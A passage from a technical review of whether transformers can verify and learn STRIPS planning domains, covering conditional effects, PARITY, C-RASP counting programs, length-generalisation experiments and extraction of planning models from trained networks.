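This changes when actions have conditional effects, which occur only if some further condition holds in the current state. Höller and colleagues prove that STRIPS with conditional effects can describe every regular language, meaning every language a finite automaton recognises. Their construction has one atom for each state of the automaton and one action for each input symbol. Each action's conditional effects encode the automaton's transitions for that symbol, such as "if the atom for state 3 is true, make the atom for state 5 true".

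Sarrof and colleagues use a more natural example, the puzzle Lights Out. Pressing a lamp in a five-by-five grid flips it and its direct neighbours, and the goal is to turn every lamp off. Each press turns an affected lamp off if it is on, and on if it is off. These two conditional effects form a toggle, which plain STRIPS lacks. With a single lamp that starts off, the valid plans are those with an even number of presses, which form the language (aa)*.

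The proof that Lights Out isn't star-free translates PARITY into it. PARITY is the set of strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's, and it is known not to be star-free. The translation uses three lamps in a row, all off at the start. Pressing the left lamp flips the left and middle ones, and pressing the middle lamp flips all three, so the two presses together flip only the right lamp. Each a becomes "press left, press middle", and each b becomes "press middle, press middle", which has no net effect. The plan ends with every lamp off exactly when the number of a's is even. If a star-free language contained exactly the valid Lights Out plans, PARITY would be star-free too. A masked hard-attention transformer therefore can't verify these plans at every length.

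Position embeddings don't help with PARITY. Yang and colleagues show that with sinusoidal embeddings, which encode each position as values of periodic functions, their transformers recognise exactly the regular languages in AC⁰. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates. These languages include (aa)*, because the last position determines whether the length is even. PARITY isn't among them, because the a's can be anywhere among the b's and the string's length doesn't determine whether the number of a's is even.

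Some conditional effects don't make a domain harder for a transformer to express. In Heavy Grippers, another domain from Sarrof and colleagues, picking up a ball drains the robot's battery only if the ball is heavy. Since no action changes a ball's weight, picking up a particular ball always has the same effect on the battery. Each action therefore still makes an atom true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged.

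### What it costs to split an action

Splitting each action into cases removes the toggle. Sarrof and colleagues replace "press the corner lamp" with eight actions, one for each on/off combination of the corner lamp and its two neighbours. Each action has its combination as the precondition and a fixed set of effects, so the domain is plain STRIPS again.

With one lamp, the split produces two actions, "press while off" and "press while on". The valid plans change from (aa)* to (ab)*, which is star-free. Whoever writes the plan now has to do the counting, because choosing the right action requires knowing whether the lamp is on. The checker only has to compare each action's precondition with the last press that affected the lamp. Höller and colleagues don't allow the split actions to be renamed to their original names afterwards, because renaming would let STRIPS imitate conditional effects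 and would remove the difference between the two formalisms. The two versions are also different problems for a transformer, and trained models do far better on the split one, as the next section describes.

The cost is exponential in the number of lamps that a press affects. On the five-by-five grid, the numbers are as follows.

| Position of the lamp | Lamps of this kind | Lamps flipped by a press | Versions of the action | Actions in total |
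|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 4 | 3 | 8 | 32 |
| Edge | 12 | 4 | 16 | 192 |
| Interior | 9 | 5 | 32 | 288 |
| All | 25 | | | 512 |

The original game has 25 actions. If preconditions can only require atoms to be true, the split game also needs an atom "this lamp is off" for every lamp, which doubles the total to 50 atoms. The split game is still manageable, but a switch that flipped all 25 lamps would need 2²⁵ versions, more than 33 million.

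### Softmax, precision and deeper limits

Hard attention is an idealisation, and other assumptions change the answer. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) study softmax transformers with fixed-precision numbers, strict masking and no position encodings. Fixed precision limits how many attention weights can be nonzero, so a head that spreads its attention over too many positions outputs zero. Li and Cotterell prove that these transformers have exactly the expressive power of a logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". Equivalently, they recognise exactly the languages of automata that never return to a state after leaving it.

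That excludes even Blocksworld with one block, where picking the block up and putting it down restores the starting state. Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of languages, and the results were consistent with this limit. The networks generalised perfectly to longer strings for every language they tested inside the predicted class and made errors on every language outside it.

These networks cannot find the latest action that affected an atom, which a plan checker needs to do. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) show in *Unique Hard Attention* that hard attention is only as expressive as fixed-precision softmax attention if ties always go to the earliest position. A head of this kind can find the first action that affected an atom, but not the latest. They suggest that this explains why Liu and colleagues' transformers made errors on flip-flop strings. It may also partly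 explain why position encodings that favour recent tokens work well, since these approximate a preference for the latest match. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) shows that heads that average over ties can select the latest match exactly if each score includes a small term that grows with position.

Softmax attention can express more when it has more precision. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, a head can average over the whole input without losing the small weights, and the network can recover counts from the average. Counting adds and deletes is enough for Blocksworld, and the language C-RASP, which the next section introduces, formalises this approach. Yang and colleagues mention a soft-attention transformer by Chiang and Cholak that computes PARITY, so some transformers can express Lights Out even though those with masked hard attention can't. Yang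 and colleagues add that transformers can't learn PARITY in practice.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every problem a softmax transformer with logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers can solve is in TC⁰, a class defined like AC⁰ but with additional gates that test whether a majority of their inputs are 1. PARITY is in TC⁰. Permutation tracking is the standard example of a regular language that probably isn't. In one version, five cups each cover a different ball, and each of ten actions swaps the contents of two particular cups. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that deciding whether a list of swaps returns every ball to its original cup is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. If TC⁰ contained this problem, it would contain all of NC¹. Most theorists doubt that it does, but nobody has ruled it out.

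The swaps are easy to write with conditional effects, so there are planning domains with only a few objects whose plans a fixed-depth transformer probably can't verify at every length. Splitting the actions works here too. If each swap names the two balls it moves, there are 200 actions instead of ten, and the valid plans form a star-free language.

| Fixed-depth transformer | What it can recognise | Blocksworld with fixed blocks | Lights Out, 25 actions | Cups, 10 actions |
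|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, fixed precision, no position encodings | languages of automata that never return to a state | no | no | no |
| Hard attention to the latest match, no position embeddings | exactly the star-free languages | yes | no | no |
| The same with sinusoidal embeddings | exactly the regular languages in AC⁰ | yes | no | no |
| Softmax, logarithmic precision | at most TC⁰ | yes | yes | only if TC⁰ = NC¹ |

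### Checking a plan and finding one

All these results assume a fixed planning problem and let only the plan grow. Complexity theorists usually make the problem part of the input, including its atoms, actions, starting state and goal. A program can still verify a plan in one pass, in time polynomial in the length of the input, even with conditional effects. For plain STRIPS, it can also check the preconditions in parallel, because the last-write principle lets it check each one separately. Conditional effects make verification harder to parallelize, because a plan can then evaluate a logic circuit one gate at a time ("if x and y are on, turn z on").

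Deciding whether any plan exists is much harder. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (2026) notes that his result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, the problem is NP-hard, but it is not known whether it is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

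Each step of a plan is easy to check, but plans can be too long for this to put the planning problem in NP. Consider a binary counter with n bits, in which the kth action requires bit k to be 0 and all lower bits to be 1, then sets bit k and clears the lower ones. Only one action is applicable at a time, so getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions. With 20 bits, the only plan has 1,048,575 steps. Checking a plan takes time proportional to its length, which here is exponential in the size of the problem's description. It takes little memory, however, to search for a plan, because a program can guess one action at a time and store only the current state. Lauer and colleagues use this method to show that a richer planning formalism is also in PSPACE.

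This means that no transformer with fixed weights and logarithmic precision can decide in one forward pass, for every STRIPS problem, whether a plan exists. Problems in the version of TC⁰ that Merrill and Sabharwal use need only logarithmic memory, and some problems solvable with polynomial memory provably can't be solved with logarithmic memory. Unlike the limit on tracking cups, this limit doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

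The limit applies to the hardest problems that STRIPS can describe, and particular domains can be far easier. In Blocksworld, every arrangement of blocks can be reached from every other by way of the table, so deciding whether a plan exists is trivial, and PSPACE-completeness doesn't explain a model's failure to produce one. The argument also applies only to a single pass. A model that writes intermediate text has more computational power, because it runs a new pass for every token and can store partial results in the text.

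## Can a transformer trained on short plans learn to check longer ones?

A network can fit every plan in its training set with a method that fails on longer plans. Length generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training, is therefore the natural test of whether the network has learned a correct procedure. Sarrof and colleagues ask in which planning domains we should expect an ordinary softmax transformer to generalise this way. Their answer depends on whether a network can determine by counting which atoms are true.

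### A programming language for counting

In 2024 Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP, a small programming language related to B-RASP. The attention operation in B-RASP selects one position, while the corresponding operation in C-RASP counts positions. Each line of a program computes a truth value or a whole number for every position i in the input. The central operation is

C(i) := # [j ≤ i] P(j),

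which counts the positions up to i where an earlier line P is true. A program can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine truth values with AND and NOT. The variant C-RASP[Pos] can look up the token a fixed distance back, such as the previous one. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), C-RASP has become the standard formalism for studying softmax transformers with a causal mask.

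Counting suits softmax because a head that scores every position equally averages their values. Suppose a head's value is 1 at each action that adds "B is clear" and 0 elsewhere. If three of the first 20 positions hold such an action, the head outputs 3/20. If a second head does the same for deletes and outputs 2/20, the feed-forward layer can subtract one from the other because both have the same denominator. To test whether the difference is exactly one action, the layer compares it with 1/20, which a third head supplies by giving the value 1 only to the symbol that starts every input. The gap between the outputs for counts of 0 and 1 shrinks as the input grows, so the theory assumes feed-forward layers that can jump abruptly from 0 to 1, which real layers can only approximate.

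### From a program to a prediction about training

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connected C-RASP programs to length generalisation. They analysed an idealised learner instead of gradient descent. For each n, the learner considers transformers that can read inputs up to length n and are correct on every input up to length n/2, then picks the simplest or nearly the simplest. Complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes a penalty for attention that depends only on the distance between two positions, since a network could acquire such attention at distances that never occur in training.

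Huang and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP[Pos] program exists for a task, then from some n onwards every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to the full length n. A program corresponds to a single algorithm whose complexity stays bounded at every length, so the learner never needs to pick anything much more complex. Only finitely many algorithms lie below that bound. Each wrong one fails on some input, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are long enough to include that input, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

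The theorem gives no practical estimate of how long the training inputs must be. It also assumes that the learner fits every input up to length n/2 perfectly, while a real training run covers only a tiny sample of them. In their conference slides, Sarrof and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees concern idealised learning, not actual gradient descent.

The prediction of failure is less certain than the prediction of success, because a program guarantees that the idealised learner will generalise, while a proof that no program exists only removes that guarantee. The other evidence that transformers fail without a program is experimental. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers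 generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. Standard measures of a language's complexity, including circuit complexity, predicted the results much less well.

### When counting is enough

Sarrof and colleagues identify two kinds of STRIPS domain in which a program can verify plans by counting. The first is the delete-free domain, where actions only add atoms. Planners often use delete-free versions of a domain to estimate how far a state is from the goal. An atom that becomes true in such a domain stays true, so it is true now if

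(1 if it was true at the start, otherwise 0) + (number of adds so far) ≥ 1.

The second is the well-formed domain, in which every effect of an action changes the truth value of its atom whenever the action is applied, as in Blocksworld. An action can therefore add an atom only when the atom is false and delete it only when it is true, so adds and deletes of the same atom must alternate. As a result, the sum introduced earlier for Blocksworld, initial value plus adds minus deletes, alternates between 0 and 1 and always equals the atom's truth value, however long the plan is.

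The complete program reads the starting state, the plan and the goal, with a separator after each. It counts separators to tell which part a token belongs to, and uses lookups at fixed distances to recognise each grounded action from its name and objects. It keeps the sum above for every atom, and tests each action's preconditions against the sums one position earlier, which don't yet include the action's own effects. It then counts the failed actions and accepts the plan if there are none and every goal atom is true.

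As in the STRIPS Transformer, values can be wrong after an inapplicable action without changing the verdict on the whole plan. For example, if a Blocksworld plan picks up block A twice in a row, the sum for "the hand is empty" falls to −1, but the program has already detected the violation.

### When the order matters

The sum fails in general STRIPS, as the example of the coloured balls showed, because an action may add an atom that is already true. No other formula based on the two counts would work either. Take an atom that starts out false and compare two traces:

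| Trace | Adds − deletes | Is the atom true at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| add, add, delete | 2 − 1 = 1 | no |
| add, delete, add | 2 − 1 = 1 | yes |

Both traces contain exactly two adds and one delete, so a program has to use their order.

C-RASP[Pos] programs can use order to some extent. Looking up the last action distinguishes these two traces, but this stops working if the plan continues with actions that don't affect the atom. Sarrof and colleagues reduce the problem to a small version of Liu and colleagues' flip-flop task. The domain has a single atom, which starts out false and has to be true at the end, and three actions without preconditions: *a* deletes the atom, *b* adds it and *e* does nothing. A plan is valid if it contains a *b* followed only by *e*'s, which is written Σ\*be\*.

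Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP[Pos] program recognises Σ\*be\*. The obvious program would need to count the *b*'s that have no *a* between them and the current position i. The counting operation can't check this condition, because for a *b* at position j it can test only what came before j or whether j lies a fixed distance before i. The proof also rules out indirect ways of recognising the language.

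Researchers observed this failure in practice before they had a theory of it. In 2023 Liu and colleagues called the errors that transformers make on flip-flop strings "attention glitches", and attributed part of the problem to the dilution of softmax weights over long inputs. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, Σ\*be\* was one of the four languages on which transformers failed to generalise, although a two-state machine can recognise it.

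Conditional effects add a second obstacle, the PARITY problem, which Lights Out contains. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP[Pos] program recognises PARITY. A program can count the presses, but it has no operation for dividing a count by two and taking the remainder.

### More objects than in training

C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet, so its programs need separate lines for each grounded action, and adding a block to Blocksworld requires a new program. Sarrof and colleagues therefore developed C\*-RASP, which divides the alphabet into a fixed set of action and predicate names and a set of object names that can grow. A program can refer directly to actions and predicates by name, but it can only compare object names with each other.

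The comparison uses a match predicate, which is true of positions i and j if certain tokens near i equal certain tokens near j. Consider a robot's action pick(b, r, g), which picks up ball b in room r with gripper g and requires the atom at(b, r). If the action's last token is at position i and the atom's last token is at position j, the match predicate is

c(i − 2) = c(j − 1) and c(i − 1) = c(j),

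where c(i) is the token at position i. The first equation compares the balls and the second compares the rooms. The same line works for any ball and any room, so the program has the form of a lifted schema. To check the precondition, it counts matches with the starting state and with earlier actions that add the atom, then subtracts matches with earlier actions that delete it.

Sarrof and colleagues also describe how attention could count these matches. One set of heads copies the nearby object names to where they are needed. Another head gives the same highest score to the symbol that starts the input and to every earlier position that matches completely. The start symbol has the value 1 and the other positions have the value 0. With m matches, m + 1 positions share the attention equally, so the head outputs 1/(1 + m), or 1/4 for three matches. Scores grow with the logarithm of the input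 length, which makes the total weight on partial matches negligible. A feed-forward layer that computes 1/x then recovers the count. This last step is another idealisation, and it gets harder for large counts because the head's outputs for 50 and 51 matches differ by less than 0.0004.

The learning model changes in the same way as the language. For each n, the learner sees only inputs up to length n/2 whose object numbers span a range of at most n/2, and it must choose a transformer for inputs up to length n with correspondingly more objects. It may consider only transformers that distinguish objects by the differences between their numbers. Sarrof and colleagues prove that a C\*-RASP program guarantees that this learner generalises to longer inputs and more objects at once. Their results for planning follow.

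| Kind of domain | Fixed set of objects | Growing set of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | always has a C-RASP[Pos] program | always has a C\*-RASP program |
| Well-formed | always has a C-RASP[Pos] program | always has a C\*-RASP program |
| STRIPS without restrictions | some domains have none | some domains have none |
| Conditional effects | some domains have none | some domains have none |

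The negative results carry over from the fixed to the growing case because C\*-RASP is no more powerful than C-RASP[Pos] when the alphabet is finite. These results show only that some domains are hard, so a domain that is neither delete-free nor well-formed can still be easy to verify.

### Three domains in matched versions

Sarrof and colleagues tested these predictions with a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers, twelve heads per layer and learned position embeddings. They trained it from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested it on plans of up to 200. Each input contained the starting state, the plan and the goal, and the network had to output "correct" or "incorrect". Half the plans were invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The training sets ranged from 180,000 examples for the Lights Out domain to 1.72 million for Colors, and they trained each network four times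 with different random seeds.

Each domain came in two versions that differ in the property under test:

- In Heavy Grippers, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Moving charges its battery, while dropping a ball or picking up a heavy one drains it. In the well-formed version every effect has to change something, so the robot may move only when its battery is empty. The delete-free version drops all deletes, so a robot that has visited three rooms counts as being in all of them.
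- In Colors, actions add a colour to a bag or remove it. The STRIPS version allows a plan to add a colour that is already in the bag or remove one that isn't, with no effect. The well-formed version forbids both.
- In Lights Out, one version is the original game with conditional effects, and the well-formed version uses the 512 split actions.

On plans of 101 to 200 actions, both versions of Heavy Grippers and the well-formed versions of Colors and Lights Out stayed accurate. Accuracy on STRIPS Colors fell as plans got longer, and on Lights Out with conditional effects it never rose above chance. In Colors and Heavy Grippers, longer plans also involved more objects, so Sarrof and colleagues ran further tests that varied one and kept the other fixed. These are the results for Colors:

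| Objects | Actions in the plan | Well-formed | STRIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100 | 99.98% | 80.21% |
| 14 | 100 | 99.98% | 71.74% |
| 15 | 100 | 99.54% | 66.63% |
| 15 | 141–160 | 99.91% | 67.14% |
| 15 | 161–180 | 99.77% | 66.99% |
| 15 | 181–200 | 99.34% | 63.51% |

Colors is the most convincing of the three comparisons. Both versions have the same predicates and nearly the same actions. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy on both at the training lengths, except in one of the four runs on the STRIPS version, which Sarrof and colleagues excluded. The difference appears only on sizes not seen in training, where the theory predicts it.

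The table also suggests that most of the fall comes from the extra objects. The training data had about a quarter as many bag-colour pairs as actions, which implies about 25 pairs and ten objects for a plan of 100 actions. Fifteen objects, divided as evenly as possible, make 56 pairs. In a random plan, the last action to affect a given pair is then about 56 actions back on average, compared with 25 in training. More objects therefore mean more irrelevant actions between a write and the check that depends on it, which is what makes flip-flop hard. More objects also give the network more atoms to check. Counting doesn't depend on the length of these gaps, and performance on the well-formed version hardly drops.

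In Heavy Grippers, both versions did well:

| Objects | Actions in the plan | Well-formed | Delete-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100 | 100 | 100.00% | 99.48% |
| 101–120 | 100 | 100.00% | 98.24% |
| 121–140 | 100 | 100.00% | 96.15% |
| 140 | 140–159 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 140 | 160–179 | 100.00% | 98.32% |
| 140 | 180–199 | 98.12% | 90.12% |

The upper half of this table is a mild test because, under the rule for generating training data, a plan of 100 actions has between about 74 and 129 objects. The delete-free version has its two lowest figures, 96.15% and 90.12%, in the rows where the ratio of objects to actions reaches or passes the limits of that rule. The network may have partly adapted to the usual training ratio.

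### What the tests leave open

Lights Out is weaker evidence for counting than it seems, because in the well-formed version a network can reach 100% by reading only the last action. Each action's name in this version shows which of the affected lamps are on. A valid plan ends with all lamps off, so every lamp affected by its last press must be on beforehand. Sarrof and colleagues made each invalid plan by replacing this press with another applicable one. Just before the original press, only the lamps it affects are on, and every other press on the grid affects at least one other lamp. The replacement's name therefore always shows some lamp as off.

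The version with conditional effects has no such shortcut, because the name of a press doesn't show the state of any lamp. The network was at chance on this version even for plans of the training lengths, so it never learned the task, whereas the theory predicts only a failure to generalise from short plans to long ones.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether the networks check every action. In Colors and Lights Out, all invalid plans consist of applicable actions but fail to reach the goal. Heavy Grippers does include plans with an inapplicable action, but it is always the last one. No test plan has an inapplicable action before the last step, so a network that checked only the last action and the goal could classify every test plan correctly.

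Sarrof and colleagues drew object names at random from a fixed list long enough for the largest problems, so the networks had seen all the names in training and only had to handle more of them at once. This fits the theory's suggestion of shifting object numbers at random during training so that every name gets a trained embedding. But it doesn't show that a network could handle a block whose name it had never seen. The researchers also used plans of 101 to 200 actions, along with shorter ones, to choose the best checkpoint from each training run. This could only help the networks on long plans, so their failure on STRIPS Colors is stronger evidence of a limitation, while their successes are slightly weaker evidence that they can check longer plans.

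### How common are well-formed domains?

How much the positive results matter depends on how many planning domains are well-formed. Sarrof and colleagues manually checked the ten domains from the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. For seven of them, the official problem generator can produce only well-formed instances.

Checking whether a domain is well-formed involves more than reading its action definitions. In the Ferry domain, boarding a car makes "the car is on the ferry" true. The action requires the car to be at a location, but it doesn't explicitly require that the car not already be on the ferry. The generator starts every car at exactly one location, boarding removes the car from that location, and only leaving the ferry puts it back at one. A car is therefore never at a location and on the ferry at the same time, so boarding always changes the atom and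 Ferry is well-formed.

Satellite is not well-formed because a satellite can take the same image twice, and the second time adds an atom that is already true. The sum for "the image exists" then reaches 2, and a program that tests for exactly 1 would wrongly treat the atom as false. No action deletes this atom, so the delete-free test of "at least 1" would handle it correctly. A program that chose the appropriate test for each atom could handle some domains outside both classes. The remaining obstacle is an atom that a plan can both add and delete redundantly, as in STRIPS Colors.

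### Why expressible plans can still be hard to learn

Núñez-Molina and colleagues showed that a B-RASP program, and therefore a transformer with hard attention, can verify plans in every STRIPS domain. But Sarrof and colleagues don't expect transformers to generalise in some of these domains. The two results are compatible because they concern different networks and different questions.

A hard-attention network for Σ\*be\* only needs to mark *a* and *b* as relevant, and the same weights work at every length. The recipe for imitating this with softmax requires scores that grow with the length of the trace. So some weights work for plans of up to 100 actions and others work for plans of up to 200, but the first set may not work on the longer plans. Training only on short plans does not reward attention that is sharper than those plans require. The idealised learner even penalises it, because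 larger weights count as more complex.

This is consistent with the results on STRIPS Colors, where the networks were almost perfect at the training lengths and worse at longer ones. It also means a different attention rule could change the outcome. For example, Sarrof and colleagues' negative results concern softmax attention and don't apply to stick-breaking attention.

The theory also covers only transformers with learned absolute position embeddings or none, not the rotary embeddings that many language models use. It assumes that the network produces its answer in a single pass. A model that first writes a chain of thought could record the state after each action, and would then need to look back only one step.

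The theory covers verifying plans, not generating them. The proofs of the negative results use valid plans that contain loops, such as a long series of actions that change nothing. Loops make a plan longer, so a planner that looks for short plans might never produce the inputs on which a softmax checker fails. But generating a plan also requires choosing actions that lead to the goal, and counting adds and deletes doesn't help with that choice.

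## Can a planning model be learned from action traces and read out of the network?

A network that can only classify actions as valid or invalid can still help find plans if its rules can be extracted as a STRIPS model and given to a conventional planner. Núñez-Molina and colleagues tested this by training transformers on traces from a hidden STRIPS domain, extracting a model from each network, and having a planner solve new problems with it. They knew the true domain, so they could check every plan exactly.

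### The training task

The experiments cover five domains, each in a small version with fewer than 50 atoms and a large one with 50 to 100:

- Blocksworld, with five or eight blocks
- Ferry, in which a ferry carries five or eight cars between ports
- N-puzzle, with five or eight sliding tiles
- Maze, on a 5×5 or 7×7 grid
- Logistics, in which trucks and an airplane deliver packages in three or five cities

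For each version, a random walk produced 100,000 training traces of up to 50 actions, with all lengths equally likely. At each step the generator picked an applicable or an inapplicable action with equal probability and recorded which it was. An inapplicable action left the state unchanged. The 200,000 test traces had up to 200 actions each. Half of them contained only applicable actions, and in the other half only the last action was inapplicable. The large maze needed training traces of up to 200 actions, and its test traces had up to 400.

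In the main set-up, each trace starts with init actions that specify the initial state and ends with test actions that query atoms in the final state. At each position, the network outputs the probability that the action is inapplicable. A trace counts as correct only if the network classifies every action correctly, including the init and test actions.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues compared four networks, with three random seeds for each. The STRIPS Transformer had 50 or 100 heads, enough for every atom. The stick-breaking transformer is an ordinary multi-layer decoder except that it uses stick-breaking attention and no position encodings, and its heads are not tied to atoms. The two baselines use softmax attention. One has sinusoidal position encodings, and the other has rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between positions.

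### Accuracy on longer traces

The stick-breaking transformer and both baselines classified at least 99.4% of the training traces correctly in the large domains. On the test traces they differed widely:

| Large domain | Test traces no longer than in training | Stick-breaking | Softmax, sinusoidal | Softmax, rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 25% | 99.8% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Ferry | 25% | 99.9% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
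| N-puzzle | 25% | 99.7% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Logistics | 25% | 98.7% | 28.1% | 41.2% |
| Maze | 50% | 95.8% | 51.0% | 57.8% |

The first column of percentages follows from how the test lengths were drawn. The sinusoidal network's scores are very close to those percentages, so it probably got the traces of familiar length right and nearly all the longer ones wrong.

The STRIPS Transformer did worse than its design would suggest. Some setting of its parameters is exactly right for every STRIPS domain, but training often failed to find it:

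| Large domain | Training accuracy, mean | Training accuracy, best run | Test accuracy, mean | Planning problems solved, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 54.4% | 97.9% | 28.6% | 53% |
| Ferry | 74.2% | 82.1% | 53.8% | 28% |
| N-puzzle | 98.6% | 99.8% | 65.0% | 63% |
| Logistics | 95.9% | 100% | 90.2% | 88% |
| Maze | 15.8% | 16.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

The best run in Logistics also reached 100% on the test traces and solved every planning problem, so training can find a correct solution. Núñez-Molina and colleagues attribute the failures to a harder optimisation problem. The OR that combines the heads probably contributes to the difficulty. One head's effect on the result is proportional to the product of (1 − y) over all the other heads, where y is a head's output. If 100 heads each start with an output of 0.1, this product is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, so almost no training signal reaches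 any one of them. The researchers started the queries and keys close to zero in these runs, which keeps the outputs small and so lessens this problem. But the score is the product of query and key, so a key near zero also weakens the signal that reaches the query.

Training accuracy also depends on how the trace encodes the starting state. When each of 100 fixed starting states had its own single setup action, the STRIPS Transformer reached 100% training accuracy on eight blocks in all three runs.

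### Reading out the model

The STRIPS Transformer's parameters have the form of a STRIPS model, so extracting that model only requires rounding them at 0.5. The rounded queries give each action's preconditions, and the rounded keys and values give its add and delete effects.

The resulting atoms needn't match the original ones. In one run on eight blocks, the extracted action "stack A on B" requires "B is clear" and two new atoms, p80 and p99. It deletes p99, which therefore behaves like "the hand holds A". Unlike the original action, it doesn't add "A is clear". The model could still be correct if its pick-up action never deletes "A is clear", because there is only one hand and so no legal action depends on whether a held block counts as clear.

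An ordinary transformer has no such parameters to round. Núñez-Molina and colleagues instead query it with test actions. To find the state after "pick-up A, stack A on B", they give the network the init actions, these two actions and the test action for "B is clear". If the predicted probability of inapplicability is below 0.5, they record the atom as true. They repeat this for every atom and after every prefix of the training traces. For the full eight-block training set, this would take about 210 million queries.

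The queries turn each trace into a sequence of predicted states with actions between them. Voting across an action's occurrences then determines its preconditions and effects. An atom becomes a precondition if it was true in the predicted state before at least 95% of the occurrences. The action's effect on an atom is the most frequent outcome between the predicted states before and after each occurrence: the atom became true, became false or didn't change. For "stack A on B" with eight blocks, the preconditions and effects extracted from the stick-breaking transformer exactly matched the standard definition.

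Voting gives the correct effect as long as the correct outcome is the most frequent one, even if many individual readings are wrong. This probably explains why extracting a good planning model takes less data than training a good classifier. With eight blocks, the stick-breaking transformer needed 1,000 training traces to produce an extracted model that solved every planning problem. It needed 5,000 to classify over 90% of the test traces correctly, and 100,000 to reach 99.9%.

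Unlike a linear probe, this method relies on the network's own output, so the information it finds affects what the network predicts. But it doesn't show that the network uses the same information to make predictions about ordinary actions. One set of heads could produce the output for the "B is clear" test while another produced the output for "pick-up B".

### Planning with the extracted model

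Mimir, a standard planner, takes the extracted model with a new starting state and goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal under the learned rules. An estimate of the remaining distance guides the search, which does not use the network. If the learned rules are correct, the plan is also valid in the true domain.

Mimir solved every problem in the large versions of four domains and 98% in the large maze, using models extracted from the stick-breaking transformer. In problems with eight blocks, the plans averaged 27 actions and had up to 54, and Mimir took about eight milliseconds to find one.

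A transformer could classify traces accurately and still yield a poor planning model. When the traces for the large maze came from only 50 starting states, the stick-breaking transformer classified all the test traces correctly, yet the planner using the extracted model solved only 64% of the problems. With 100 starting states, it solved 99%. In every failure, the planner found no plan, which Núñez-Molina and colleagues take as a sign that the model wrongly rules out some legal actions. The 95% rule may be responsible. If a cell happened to be free in nearly all the mazes in which some move occurred, the rule would require that cell to be free for the move.

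In the large Logistics domain with 50 starting states, using models from the STRIPS Transformer led to a plan with an inapplicable action on 26% of the problems and to no plan on 20%.

### Do the softmax networks know the rules?

The softmax baselines also gave good planning models when the queries used the short training traces. These models solved every problem in four domains and 98% in the maze, the same as those from the stick-breaking transformer. The baselines' models were far worse when the queries used the long test traces. Models from the sinusoidal network solved at most 1% of the problems in any domain, and models from the rotary network solved 32% in Logistics, 25% in Ferry and almost none elsewhere. Models from the stick-breaking transformer still solved 93% in the maze and every problem in the other domains.

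The softmax networks may learn the local rules but fail to carry them over long traces. The results on short traces support the first part of this explanation. During training, test actions came only at the end of a trace, so the network had to evaluate them at points where it had never seen them in that trace. This is a mild form of generalisation, because the prefixes resemble shorter training traces. But the extracted rules come from the voting, and the network needn't store them as rules. A network that tracked each atom by counting adds and deletes would give the same extracted model.

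The second half needs more care because scoring whole traces magnifies small errors. Eight-block test traces that are longer than the training traces have on average about 125 ordinary actions, plus roughly 95 init and test actions. A network that misjudged one action in a hundred, independently of the others, would get only about 11% of these traces completely right. If the rotary network judged all the traces of familiar length correctly, it must also have been right on about 15% of the longer ones, and an accuracy of 99.1% per action would be enough to produce that result.

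The failed planning models are better evidence of a real loss of accuracy, because extracting them doesn't require a whole trace to be correct. About 56% of the actions in the test traces come after the fiftieth. If the network makes no errors up to that point, it must get a true precondition wrong before about 9% of the later actions for that precondition to drop below the 95% threshold. So errors of 1% spread evenly over all atoms can't explain the failure, but a network that is right about most atoms most of the time could still produce a useless model. Per-action accuracy at each position would show how quickly the softmax networks get worse, but Núñez-Molina and colleagues report only whole-trace scores.

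### Why did softmax fail where the theory predicts success?

Blocksworld and Ferry are well-formed, and Sarrof and colleagues found that softmax networks stay accurate on longer plans in such domains. Their guarantee covers only an idealised learner, so there is no formal contradiction, but several differences between the experiments could also explain the gap.

Position encodings are the most likely cause of the sinusoidal network's failure on longer traces. Its accuracy seems to collapse just beyond the training length, whether that is 50 actions or, in the large maze, 200. A training input on eight blocks has at most 149 tokens: up to 18 init actions, 50 ordinary actions and 81 tests. Longer traces push the last tests into positions that never occurred in training, and one wrong answer there makes the whole trace count as wrong. Sarrof and colleagues suggest shifting positions, like object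 numbers, by a random offset during training, but Núñez-Molina and colleagues don't mention doing this. The theory doesn't cover the rotary network's encoding.

This leaves the reason for the stick-breaking transformer's success unclear, because it differs from the baselines in both its attention rule and its lack of position encodings. Testing a softmax network without position encodings would separate the two effects, but Núñez-Molina and colleagues did not include this baseline. The theoretical guarantee extends to such a network for Blocksworld, because each action is a single token here and a counting program therefore needs no lookups at fixed distances. If the network generalised, stick-breaking attention would not be necessary for these domains.

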